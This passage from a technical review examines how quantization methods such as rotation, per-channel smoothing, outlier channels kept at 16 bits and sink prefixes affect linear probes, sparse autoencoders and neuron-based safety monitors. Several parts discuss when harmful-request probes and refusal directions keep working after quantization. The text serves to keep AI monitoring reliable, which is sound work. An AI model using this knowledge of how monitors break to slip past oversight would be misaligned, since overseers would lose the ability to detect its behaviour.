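Their result is still relevant because Duan found that pruning and quantization harm largely the same features. Duan pruned the models until their perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit versions, then ranked features by damage under each method. The rank correlation was 0.98. Gupte and colleagues probably got a more favourable result because they mainly measured how well the SAE as a whole reconstructs activations, which can stay fairly good while many individual features drift.

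Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted neurons whose output stays near zero on every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.4% of neurons met this description at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The number of neurons that strongly influence the answer changed more, rising from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 at 4 bits and falling from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral 7B. These counts are only indirect evidence about frozen probes and SAEs, because a count can stay the same while the neurons included in it change.

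Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured the separation d between harmful and harmless prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. It fell from 5.67 standard deviations at 16 bits to 5.42 at 4 bits, a loss of 4.4%. Under the bell-curve model, the AUC would be above 0.9999 in both cases. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 16 pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 16-bit value runs from 4.03 to 10.30. Messenger's method also finds a new direction for each model, so the result shows that the classes remain separable after quantization but doesn't show whether a probe trained before quantization would still separate them.

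*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites work by Chhabra and Khalili showing that the direction linked to refusal survives 8-bit quantization and AWQ. It also cites an audit by Kadadekar in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 percentage points in some quantized versions. A probe can therefore keep detecting harmful requests after the model has become more willing to answer them.

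### Whether outliers cause the damage

Neither of Duan's studies tests whether outliers cause the losses. The SAE study rounds only weights, as do GPTQ, AWQ and the 4-bit bitsandbytes method in the monitor study. The activations keep their higher precision, so a large value cannot increase their rounding step. The monitor study's other two methods do round activations, but 8-bit bitsandbytes handles outliers separately and SmoothQuant shrinks them first, so the study never rounds activations with outliers left untreated.

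Outliers could still contribute indirectly. Matrix multiplication multiplies each weight by an activation, so the same weight error changes the output 200 times as much when the activation is 60 as when it is 0.3. To measure their role, a researcher could round a model's activations with and without special treatment for outliers and run the same frozen probe on both versions.

Both studies also used small open models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. *ProbeX* extends the probe results to 70 billion parameters, but there is no similar test for SAE features. None of the methods in Duan's studies rotates the residual stream. Such a rotation would break a frozen probe even without rounding error.

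The clearest link between outliers and damage comes from number formats that represent large values poorly. In *Lost in Quantization*, Silva, Silva and colleagues (2026) converted Llama 3 8B to the FP8 format E4M3 without first scaling the values to suit it. Perplexity rose by 18% on English text and 3.9% on Brazilian Portuguese. The English activations had rarer but larger spikes, above 35. Silva and colleagues attribute the larger increase in English perplexity to saturation, where a format replaces values beyond its limit with the limit. An 8-bit integer method with outlier handling preserved perplexity in both languages.

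Saturation may not be the whole explanation, because E4M3 can represent values up to 448 and a spike of 35 is far below that limit. But neighbouring E4M3 values between 32 and 64 are 4 apart, so rounding can shift such a spike by up to 2, which is more than the size of many ordinary activations. The study also compares two languages without removing the spikes, so other differences between the texts could contribute. It deliberately used a naive conversion and did not test probes. *ProbeX* found that probes survived FP8, so the format is not necessarily a problem.

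Gemma 3's activations can exceed the largest value float16 can represent. When Khatri ran the 4-billion-parameter version in that format, every recorded value at the three deeper layers became "not a number", for every text and batch size, which left probes there with no usable input. Gemma's probes worked normally in bfloat16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a far wider range at lower precision.

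## Do rotation and per-channel scaling help an interpreter?

Quantization researchers often handle outliers by replacing a model's activations with equivalent ones that are easier to round. Rotation spreads each large value over many coordinates, while per-channel scaling divides each coordinate by its own constant. Both methods adjust the weights to compensate, so only rounding changes the model's output.

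Rotation changes almost nothing that probes and SAEs depend on, though it can stop standardization from working. Per-channel scaling changes what a probe or an SAE learns.

### How rotation works

To rotate a vector x, the method multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix R, which means that multiplying by the transpose Rᵀ undoes the step. The usual choice is a Hadamard matrix, in which every entry is 1/√d or −1/√d for a vector of d coordinates. With four coordinates, each new value is half the sum of the old ones, with some signs flipped:

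| Original value | Rotated value |
|---|---|
| 60 | (60 + 1 − 1 + 2) / 2 = 31 |
| 1 | (60 − 1 − 1 − 2) / 2 = 28 |
| −1 | (60 + 1 + 1 − 2) / 2 = 30 |
| 2 | (60 − 1 + 1 + 2) / 2 = 31 |

The largest value falls from 60 to 31, but the squares add up to 3,606 in both columns, so the vector's length is the same.

According to *DFRot* (2024), a method called QuIP first used such matrices to make weights easier to round. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, extended the idea to the residual stream. Their method builds the rotation into the weights:

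1. It moves the gains g of each normalization step into the matrices that read the step's output. Gains act on each coordinate separately, so a rotation could not pass through them. The rest of RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, which rotation does not change.
2. It multiplies every matrix that writes to the residual stream by R, so that W_out becomes R W_out.
3. It multiplies every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ. The key matrix W_k, for example, becomes W_k diag(g) Rᵀ, where diag(g) is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal.

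The residual stream now holds Rx instead of x. Each layer undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream, so it computes the same keys and queries as before. This adds no computation at inference.

Inside a feed-forward layer, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so the rotation cannot pass through it. QuaRot adds a Hadamard transform just before the layer's last matrix, W_down, and changes W_down to cancel it. It also rotates the vectors inside each attention head. Queries and keys get the same rotation, which leaves their dot products, the attention scores, unchanged.

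With these changes, Ashkboos and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B with 4-bit weights, activations and stored keys and values. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks. At 6 and 8 bits, plain rounding caused no loss.

Some rotations work better than others. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) tested 100 random rotations on Llama 2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, and average accuracy differed by 13 percentage points between the best and the worst. Random Hadamard matrices generally did better but still varied by up to 6 points. SpinQuant therefore trains its rotations to minimize the quantized model's loss, which took about 25 minutes for this model. With the trained rotations, and with stored keys and values also at 4 bits, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 66.9% for the unquantized model.

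### How far the peak falls

The largest value matters because it sets the rounding step. Sanjeet, Colbert and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization*, give the worst case for rounding a vector x to q bits:

length of the rounding error ≤ √d / (2^q − 2) · max|xᵢ|

They also prove a limit on the largest value after a Hadamard rotation:

max|(Rx)ᵢ| ≤ δ √d · max|xᵢ|, where δ = (|x₁| + … + |x_d|) / (d · max|xᵢ|)

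δ is the average size of the coordinates divided by the largest size. It is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and 1/d if only one is nonzero. Each rotated value is a sum of the original values multiplied by 1/√d or −1/√d, so its size is at most the sum of their sizes divided by √d, which equals δ√d times the original peak. The peak must therefore fall if δ is below 1/√d.

In a vector with one value of 60 and 4,095 others that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, δ is about 0.004, well below the threshold of 1/64. The bound limits every rotated value to about 16, but a value that large would require all the signs to line up. The outlier adds or subtracts 0.94 in each coordinate, and the peak is typically around 2. At 8 bits, the worst-case rounding error across the whole vector then falls from about 15 to 0.5. The ordinary coordinates together have a length of 19,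 so an error of 15 could have wiped out most of their information.

Sanjeet and colleagues found that rotation lowered the peak for every token they sampled from Llama 3 and Qwen3, including many with δ above the threshold.

Sanjeet and colleagues mainly study a version that needs less computation, which splits the vector into blocks and rotates each one separately. In the example, blocks of 32 coordinates would spread the outlier over only 32 places, at about 10.6 each. The corresponding bound depends on the block with the largest total size, so they reorder the coordinates to spread large values evenly between blocks. For a 4-bit version of Llama 3 1B with blocks of 16, block rotation with reordering recovered up to 90% of the perplexity benefit of a full rotation, compared with 46% without reordering.

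### How smoothing works

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) observe in *SmoothQuant* that outliers in the models they studied stay in the same channels, or coordinates, at every token. Using a separate rounding step size for each channel would therefore solve the problem. In a simulation with OPT-66B, this gave 69.4% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for the 16-bit model and 32.9% with a separate step size for each token.

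Common hardware cannot do this efficiently. A matrix multiplication adds up products over all the channels, and fast 8-bit arithmetic can apply a step size only after it has finished adding. Smoothing gets around the restriction by rescaling the channels beforehand. If X holds one token's activations in each row and W is the next weight matrix, then

Y = XW = (X · diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) · W)

Each activation channel j is divided by a constant sⱼ, and the matching row of weights is multiplied by it. The constants come from sample texts, using the rule

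sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

The setting α controls how much of the quantization difficulty moves from the activations to the weights. Suppose activations reach 60 in an outlier channel and 0.6 in an ordinary one, and the largest weight for each channel is 0.15.

| α | Largest activations, outlier and ordinary | Largest weights, outlier and ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 and 0.09 | 1 and 1 |
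| 0.5 | 3 and 0.3 | 3 and 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 9 and 0.09 |

At α = 0, the outlier channel's activations are still 100 times as large as the ordinary channel's. At α = 1, the activations match but the weights differ by a factor of 100. At α = 0.5, the activations and the weights each differ by a factor of 10, and Xiao and colleagues found that this setting worked well for the OPT and BLOOM models. They used 0.75 for GLM-130B, which has more severe outliers.

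*DFRot* objects that smoothing only transfers outliers from activations to weights and that no setting works well when the outliers are very large. The results at 4 bits support this. Liu and colleagues report that SpinQuant scored 25 points higher than SmoothQuant on Llama 2 7B.

Smoothing also does little about massive activations. It scales a channel by the same constant for every token, so it can't shrink one extreme value relative to the rest of that channel.

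### What rotation leaves unchanged

Rotation preserves the dot product of any two vectors:

(Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v

Most of the measurements and training objectives discussed so far depend on activations only through dot products, lengths and variances. Rotation therefore has no effect on them:

- **Cosine similarity** is a dot product divided by two lengths, so every score stays the same.
- **Principal components** turn with the data and keep their variances. If PC1 had 99.9% of the variance before, it has 99.9% afterward.
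- **Linear probes with an L2 penalty** have the same best solution in rotated form. The weights Rw give Rx the same score that w gives x, and they have the same length, so the penalty is equal too.
- **Difference-of-means probes** also give the same scores, because both the class averages and the activations turn by R.
- **Sparse autoencoders** can rotate their encoder and decoder with the data. Every feature then has the same activation as before, and the squared error ‖Rx − Rx̂‖² equals ‖x − x̂‖². An L1 penalty on the feature activations is also unchanged.

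Rotation also leaves the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ unchanged, because it preserves both the length of the mean and the total variance, ‖σ‖². This ratio predicts how many features start out dead, so a randomly initialized SAE has the same dead-feature problem on a rotated model.

Massive activations remain just as disruptive after rotation. The first token in Llama 2 7B has two of them, with average values of 2,557 and −1,507. A Hadamard rotation would give each of the token's 4,096 coordinates a size of about 16 or 64, depending on whether the two values partly cancel or add up. The peak would be about 40 times lower, but the vector's length would be unchanged, so it would still dominate an average over tokens.

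### What depends on the coordinates

Rotation affects methods that treat coordinates separately. Standardization is the most important of these, because it is the usual way to handle outliers in probes. For example, activations might have 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, one with variance 10⁶ and the rest with variance 1.

The first principal component lies along the large coordinate and accounts for 10⁶ / (10⁶ + 4,095), or 99.6%, of the variance. Standardizing gives every coordinate a variance of 1, which reduces the first component's share to 1/4,096, or about 0.02%.

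Now suppose a Hadamard rotation comes first. Each new coordinate mixes all the old ones equally, so each has the average variance:

(10⁶ + 4,095) / 4,096 ≈ 245

Standardization then divides every coordinate by the same number, √245, or about 15.7. That shrinks the whole dataset evenly and leaves its shape alone.

| Treatment | Variance of each coordinate | PC1's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁶ for one, 1 for the rest | 99.6% |
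| Standardize | 1 | 0.02% |
| Rotate | 245 | 99.6% |
| Rotate, then standardize | 1 | 99.6% |

Each coordinate in the last row looks ordinary on its own, but any two have a correlation of 0.996 or −0.996 because the old outlier makes up nearly all of each one. Standardizing activations from a rotated model, though it is the recommended procedure, therefore gives no benefit. Multiplying by Rᵀ first restores the original coordinates, and standardization then works.

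Searching for outliers one coordinate at a time fails for the same reason. Liu and colleagues measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for a normal distribution, at the inputs to the matrices that read from Llama 2 7B's residual stream. It was above 200 in many layers before rotation and about 3 in all of them afterward. Lower kurtosis helps rounding, but it doesn't show whether one direction still dominates. PC1's share or the lengths of the token vectors would reveal the problem both before and after rotation.

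An L1 penalty on a probe's weights also depends on the coordinates. A probe that uses a single coordinate with a weight of 1 has an L1 penalty of 1. After a Hadamard rotation, the same probe needs 4,096 weights of size 1/64, and its penalty is 64. The penalty therefore favours different probes on the two versions of the model, although both contain the same information.

Rotation could also make a probe slower to train with Adam, although none of these quantization studies tests this. When the outlier occupies one coordinate, Adam can take smaller steps there. In the rotated example, every coordinate has about the same scale, so separate step sizes do not help. Rotation does not slow ordinary gradient descent that starts from zero, because it follows the same path in rotated form.

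### Why scaling does change the problem

Dividing coordinate i by sᵢ changes lengths and angles. In the earlier example, two unrelated vectors that share a value of 60 had a cosine similarity of 0.91. Suppose smoothing divides the outlier by 20 and the other coordinates by 2, as in the middle row of the α table. The values of 60 and 0.3 then become 3 and 0.15, and the similarity falls to about 0.09.

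Scaling also changes penalties. A probe needs the weight sᵢwᵢ to give the same score after scaling, so its L2 penalty becomes

(s₁w₁)² + (s₂w₂)² + … + (s_d w_d)²

Per-channel scaling increases the relative penalty for relying on the outlier. Before scaling, an error of 0.6 in any coordinate adds 0.36 to an SAE's squared error. After scaling, the same error adds 0.0009 in the outlier coordinate and 0.09 in an ordinary one, so the ordinary coordinate counts 100 times as much. Standardization helps probes by making this kind of change.

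SmoothQuant scales down outlier channels only partway, because it scales up the matching weights to compensate and must round those too. A probe can keep its weights at full precision, so its builder can divide each channel by its full standard deviation.

The constants also depend on the next layer's weights and on each channel's largest activation in a sample of text. If a channel is very large at one token and ordinary elsewhere, its maximum is a poor measure of its usual scale. Calculating new constants for probe inputs would therefore work better than reusing those from a smoothed model.

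### Whitening

Whitening combines rotation with scaling. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations so that each coordinate lies along a principal component, and divides each one by its standard deviation:

y = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ)

The columns of E are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix D holds their variances. Because the principal components rotate with the data, whitening gives the same result for a rotated model as for the original, apart from arbitrary signs. Whitening would work in the example where standardization failed.

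*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* compares SAEs trained with and without whitening on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The table gives averages over two dictionary sizes and several levels of sparsity.

| Measure | ReLU, standard | ReLU, whitened | TopK, standard | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe on one feature | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
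| Variance explained | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Removal of misleading correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Effect on the intended class only | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made single SAE features more accurate at identifying concepts, but the SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. The scores in the last two rows measure whether deleting features removes one concept without disturbing others. Whitening improved both scores for ReLU SAEs, but the differences for TopK SAEs were small enough to be due to chance.

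The paper's explanation is that correlated inputs can make sparsity a poor guide to the true features. In a simulation with two known features, the sparsest solutions matched those features only after whitening. This supports the explanation, but only in a very simple case with two dimensions, while the models have 768 and 2,304.

The main objection to whitening is that it also enlarges directions that contain mostly noise. Suppose rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.006 in every direction. This barely matters in a direction where the signal has a standard deviation of 0.3, but if the signal's standard deviation is 0.005, more than half the variance is rounding error. Such a direction is normally too small to influence an SAE, but whitening makes it as large as any other.

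The whitening paper acknowledges that its SAEs may use part of their capacity to represent noise, and suggests combining whitening with a method for removing that noise. The paper's procedure may limit the harm because it reverses the whitening before computing the reconstruction error. Mistakes in directions with little variance then add little to that error, although the whitened activations still determine which features are active.

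Delisle and Tan compared whitening with bypass, their method of handling PC1 outside the SAE. All versions stored 64 numbers per token.

| Model | Content unexplained: standard, bypass, whitened | Total unexplained: standard, bypass, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3%, 20.2%, 19.6% | 0.040%, 0.025%, 0.096% |
| GPT-2 | 13.7%, 13.4%, 13.4% | 0.43%, 0.43%, 0.49% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1%, 21.9%, 21.8% | 0.91%, 0.90%, 0.95% |
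| Gemma 2 2B | 19.8%, 19.5%, 20.0% | 4.4%, 4.3%, 4.9% |

In Qwen2.5 7B, whitening reduced the content error by 39.4% and bypass reduced it by 37.6%. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard SAE's, while bypass lowered it. The content error can account for only a quarter of the whitened SAE's total error, so about three-quarters must lie along PC1.

The extra error did not visibly worsen Qwen's predictions. When Delisle and Tan replaced the model's activations with reconstructions, its loss was 2.505 with the standard SAE and 2.465 with either whitening or bypass. In GPT-2, whitening raised the loss from 4.114 to 4.136, while bypass left it almost unchanged at 4.116. Outside Qwen, whitening reduced content error little or not at all.

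The two methods may do so well in Qwen for the same reason. Delisle and Tan whitened only partially. They added a constant ε, equal to 0.0001 times PC1's variance, to every variance before taking the square root, so no direction could grow by more than 100 times relative to PC1. In Qwen, ε is roughly 300 times the variance of an average direction outside PC1. Most of those directions therefore kept their original proportions, and the whitening mainly shrank PC1. For the same reason, the result provides little evidence about how much noise full whitening would amplify.

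### Running a frozen probe on a rotated or smoothed model

Rotation matters most to someone who trained a probe on the original model and wants to use it on a rotated copy. The copy's residual stream holds Rx, so the old weights w would give the score w·Rx, which has almost no relation to w·x. The weights have to be replaced with Rw, which is calculated once before deployment and adds no computation afterward.

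Smoothing usually requires no such change for a probe on the residual stream. The method can build its constants into the normalization step before a layer by replacing each gain gᵢ with gᵢ/sᵢ, which rescales the activations after normalization but leaves the stream itself unchanged. This fits Duan's finding that frozen probes on the residual stream barely changed under a SmoothQuant-style method.

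| What the tool reads | On a rotated model | On a smoothed model |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, linear probe | Replace w with Rw | No change |
| Residual stream, SAE | Rotate the encoder, decoder and input bias | No change |
| Activations after normalization, linear probe | Replace w with R diag(g) w | Replace w with diag(s) w |

The gains appear in the last row because rotation moves them out of the normalization step and into the next weight matrices. A probe trained on normalized activations must also have the gains folded into its weights. If a smoothing method changes activations elsewhere, for example by scaling the residual branch, the probe needs a matching correction for that too.

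The builder needs to know R to make these changes. A random Hadamard rotation depends on randomly chosen signs, and SpinQuant's rotations come from training, so knowing the name of the method is not enough. If the distributor does not publish R, the builder can estimate it by comparing the two models' token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Let E hold the original embeddings, with one token per row, and E′ the rotated ones. A standard matrix factorization, the singular value decomposition, gives

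EᵀE′ = UΣVᵀ

and the orthogonal matrix that best maps E to E′ is UVᵀ. This matrix multiplies row vectors, so R is its transpose, VUᵀ. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, uses the same technique, called orthogonal Procrustes, to compare a model's layers. Duan's method of realigning probes with unlabelled prompts should also work, since it can fit any matrix, including a rotation.

Once the probe has the right weights, rotation can help it indirectly by reducing rounding error. The error that reaches the probe is much smaller than it would be if the activations were rounded with their outliers untreated. Rotation does not make a sink token's score any less extreme.

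### A reason to keep the original coordinates

A residual stream doesn't have to use any particular set of coordinates, although Caples and Neuhaus found that Adam tends to align outliers with the coordinate axes. Oskin trained 12-layer models with a fixed rotation inserted partway through. Across 25 training runs, thirteen different rotations gave models of the same quality. The models had only 125 million parameters, but the result agrees with the algebra. An interpreter who reads directions in the residual stream loses nothing when it is rotated, as long as they apply the same rotation to those directions.

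The neurons inside a feed-forward layer are different. The nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so their coordinates are part of the computation. Several studies from late 2026 argue that researchers can interpret these neurons directly, without an SAE:

- Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.
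- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and its loss rose by only 2.9%.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

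The question is still open. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, which makes it harder to explain any one prediction completely.

If neurons are worth reading, the extra Hadamard step in QuaRot and SpinQuant matters because it mixes all the neurons together after the nonlinear function and just before W_down. A single active neuron would become a small value in every coordinate, which destroys the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues rely on. A tool that records neurons by capturing the input to W_down, as it can in an ordinary model, would have to capture them before the Hadamard transform or reverse it. Smoothing causes less trouble because it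 can rescale a neuron but never mixes it with others.

This limits a safety monitor that uses neurons more than one built on the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone with labels can therefore train a probe on the residual stream and rotate it when necessary, while someone without labels has more reason to preserve access to the original neurons.

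## Can outliers be set aside without losing information?

Besides rotating and rescaling activations, quantization researchers sometimes treat outliers separately. They find the few channels or tokens with large values, handle those at higher precision or compute them in advance, and round the rest, so the model keeps its outliers. An interpretability researcher can ignore the outliers entirely, but that is safe only if they carry no information the researcher needs.

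### Keeping a few channels in 16 bits

Dettmers and colleagues introduced this approach to large language models in 2022. Their method, LLM.int8(), splits each matrix multiplication in two:

1. It collects every channel in which at least one activation exceeds 6 in size.
2. It multiplies those channels by the matching weights in 16 bits.
3. It rounds the other channels to 8 bits, with a separate step size for each token and for each column of weights, and multiplies them as integers.
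4. It converts the integer result back to ordinary numbers and adds the two parts.

For one token and one output, this gives

output = (sum of xᵢwᵢ over the outlier channels) + step_x · step_w · (sum of qᵢrᵢ over the other channels)

where qᵢ and rᵢ are the rounded activations and weights. In the example from the start, moving the value of 60 into the 16-bit part shrinks the rounding step for the other values from 0.47 back to about 0.008.

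About 0.1% of channels are outliers. With separate step sizes alone, a 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 16.48. Also keeping the outlier channels at 16 bits lowered it to 12.45, the same as without rounding. Handling these channels separately takes extra time, so models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters could run more slowly than at 16 bits.

### Moving the sinks into a prefix

Massive activations belong to particular tokens, but the positions of those tokens change from text to text, so a quantization method can't reserve 16 bits for them in advance. Two methods from 2024 avoid this problem by putting chosen tokens in front of every text, so that the outliers always occur there.

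Both rely on the key-value cache, where a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Later tokens depend on earlier ones only through these keys and values, so a developer can compute them once for a fixed prefix and reuse them for every text.

*Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called CushionCache. It tries every token in the vocabulary as a prefix and keeps the one that leaves the smallest rounding error in a 512-token sample. It then adds more tokens the same way until a new one does not halve the error. Finally, it trains the prefix's keys and values directly, with the model's weights frozen, to reduce both the rounding error and the prediction loss.

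Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PrefixQuant*, replaced this search with a simple count:

1. They divide each token's largest activation by the median of this value across tokens, and count the token as an outlier if the ratio exceeds 64.
2. They count how many outlier tokens a typical text contains, and which tokens they most often are after the first position.
3. They put that many of the most frequent ones in front of the text, followed by the beginning-of-sequence token.
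4. They compute the prefix's keys and values once with the unrounded model and store them.

For Llama 2 7B, the prefix is a period, a line break and the beginning-of-sequence token. Finding it took 12 seconds. Chen and colleagues report that CushionCache's search takes 12 hours for Llama 3 8B.

The gain can be large because so much of the damage comes from so few tokens. With 4-bit activations in Llama 2 7B, two tokens out of 2,048 caused 94.7% of the rounding error in the output of the second block. The prefix also removed error that rotation had left behind:

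| Treatment | Largest value entering the block's last matrix | Rounding error in the block's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 1,500 | 54.63 |
| Hadamard rotation | About 15 | 7.88 |
| Rotation and prefix | About 0.07 | 0.04 |

When Llama 3 8B's weights, activations and key-value cache were quantized to 4 bits, the prefix lowered perplexity from 11.70 to 7.53. The unquantized model had a perplexity of 6.14.

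CushionCache helped most with the coarsest rounding. With one fixed 8-bit step size for all tokens, it lowered Llama 3 8B's perplexity from 9,759 to 7.41. With a separate step size for each token, it made little difference (6.22 to 6.15), because a sink token can then worsen only its own rounding. In OPT-6.7B, rounding had done little damage, and CushionCache lowered perplexity only from 11.45 to 11.00.

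Chen and colleagues keep the prefix's keys and values in full precision, even when the model stores the others in 4 bits. This takes almost no memory, since the prefixes they list have at most four tokens. It also protects some unusually small numbers. In Llama 2 7B, the largest entry in an outlier token's key can be less than a ninth of the typical size, and rotation doesn't correct this.

*House of Cards* provides separate evidence that sinks can move. In Mistral 7B, the massive activation normally occurs at the first period. Adding a beginning-of-sequence token moves it to that token, and the period's activations become ordinary.

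### Counterparts for probes and SAEs

The method most similar to LLM.int8() is bypass, in which Delisle and Tan handle PC1 outside the SAE. LLM.int8() relies on each outlier staying in a few coordinates, because it separates out those coordinates. Bypass would work equally well on a rotated model, since it separates out a direction instead.

Dropping sink positions is the counterpart of a prefix. Kim and colleagues tested it on probes, and Delisle and Tan on SAEs.

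Using a prefix could work better than dropping positions. The model looks up the prefix's stored keys and values instead of recomputing its residual stream, so the huge values don't occur while the model runs. A monitor could then read activations at every token the user wrote, including the first. But Chen and colleagues and Son and colleagues evaluate their prefixes mainly by perplexity and task accuracy, so the benefit for monitors is inferred by analogy. A prefix also might not prevent the sinks that form in later layers of Qwen3 models, or those that a user creates by repeating a word.

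A frozen probe would need retesting on a model with a prefix. With CushionCache and 8-bit rounding, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 5.37, slightly better than the unquantized model's 5.47. The trained prefix evidently changed the model's predictions, so it may also have shifted the activations a probe reads.

Filtering out tokens with extreme norms resembles the first step of PrefixQuant. A quantized model has to fix its number formats in advance, but a monitor can check the norm of each vector as it arrives. The Qwen Team and Delisle and Tan used such filters only with SAEs, so it is unclear how a filter would affect a working monitor's alarms.

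| Quantization | Interpretability | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier channels in 16 bits | PC1 handled outside the SAE | Tested on SAEs |
| Sinks confined to a prefix | Sink positions dropped | Tested on probes and SAEs, for the first position |
| Outlier tokens found by size | Tokens with extreme norms filtered out | Tested on SAEs |
| Prefix added to the model | The same prefix, under a monitor | Analogy |
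| Prefix's keys and values in full precision | Separate record of whatever the reader drops | Analogy, except for the PC1 coefficient that bypass stores |

### Deleting outliers from the model

The main argument for keeping outliers is that models break without them. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT and related models. They looked for coordinates where the normalization step's learned gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. Setting their gains and biases to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

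This raised the loss at predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53 in BERT-base and from 1.99 to 7.85 in RoBERTa, a related model. Doing the same to randomly chosen coordinates left both losses almost unchanged. The same change to the outlier coordinates also lowered accuracy by about 28 percentage points in a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the test over five training runs and found a similar drop, from 84.5% to 58.4%.

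The similar ablation by Dettmers and colleagues suggests one reason. In the intact model, the token that received the most attention got about 40% of it on average. Removing the outlier coordinates cut this to about 20%, while removing seven random coordinates changed it by at most 0.3%. Attention became much less concentrated, so later layers received a different mix of information.

Two further results from Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that the content of the text is not confined to these coordinates. When they removed both coordinates before training BERT on a task instead of afterward, it lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points across nine sets of test data. Training can adjust the whole network, so the model may have rebuilt some of what it lost, but it still performed the tasks without the two coordinates. Removing the coordinates from the last layer alone did little harm, and the damage grew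 as they included earlier layers. The harm therefore seems to come from disturbing later computation, and a probe that reads a copy of the activations cannot disturb it.

### Zero or the usual value

Deleting an outlier removes both its usual value and its variation around that value. Sun and colleagues separated the two effects by setting massive activations either to zero or to their average values. Setting them to zero reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of medium-sized activations did no harm.

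Owen and colleagues repeated the test on many more models. They took the averages from one collection of texts and used them on three others, using one average for the first token and another for later positions. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
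| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing massive activations with their averages did almost no harm in any of these models, but replacing them with zeros had effects that ranged from mild to catastrophic. In GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, zeroing them changed perplexity by less than 1%. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models depend on their massive activations.

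The result depends on which tokens are averaged. Sun and colleagues averaged only over tokens with massive activations. An average over all tokens would be close to zero, so replacing massive activations with it would amount to deleting them. This probably explains why Qwen2.5 7B's loss rose so sharply when Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 coefficient with its average. The model needs a large value at the right tokens and not at the others.

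Even the small variation that remains may not reach the next layer. A token's massive activations tend to keep the same proportions relative to one another, so normalization divides out most of any change in their size.

PrefixQuant provides practical support for the same conclusion. Its prefix has identical keys and values for every text, and the models still work well.

### What the model needs and what varies with content

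Much of the dispute over whether outliers matter comes from experiments that measure different things.

| Experiment | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Set the value to zero inside the model | Whether later layers need the value |
| Replace it with its usual value inside the model | Whether later layers use its variation |
| Remove it from the copy that a probe reads | Whether the probe's task needs it |

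A model can depend on a value that is useless to a probe because it never changes. If an activation is 2,557 at the first token of every text, it carries no information about any particular text. Massive activations can therefore fail the zero test badly and still be safe for a probe to drop.

Outlier dimensions are harder to judge. Dettmers and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues, and Puccetti and colleagues all set them to zero, which removes both the constant part of their values and the variation around it. The results show that the models need these dimensions, but not how much information the values carry about the text. To determine that, we need to know what the values vary with.

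### Outlier dimensions and common words

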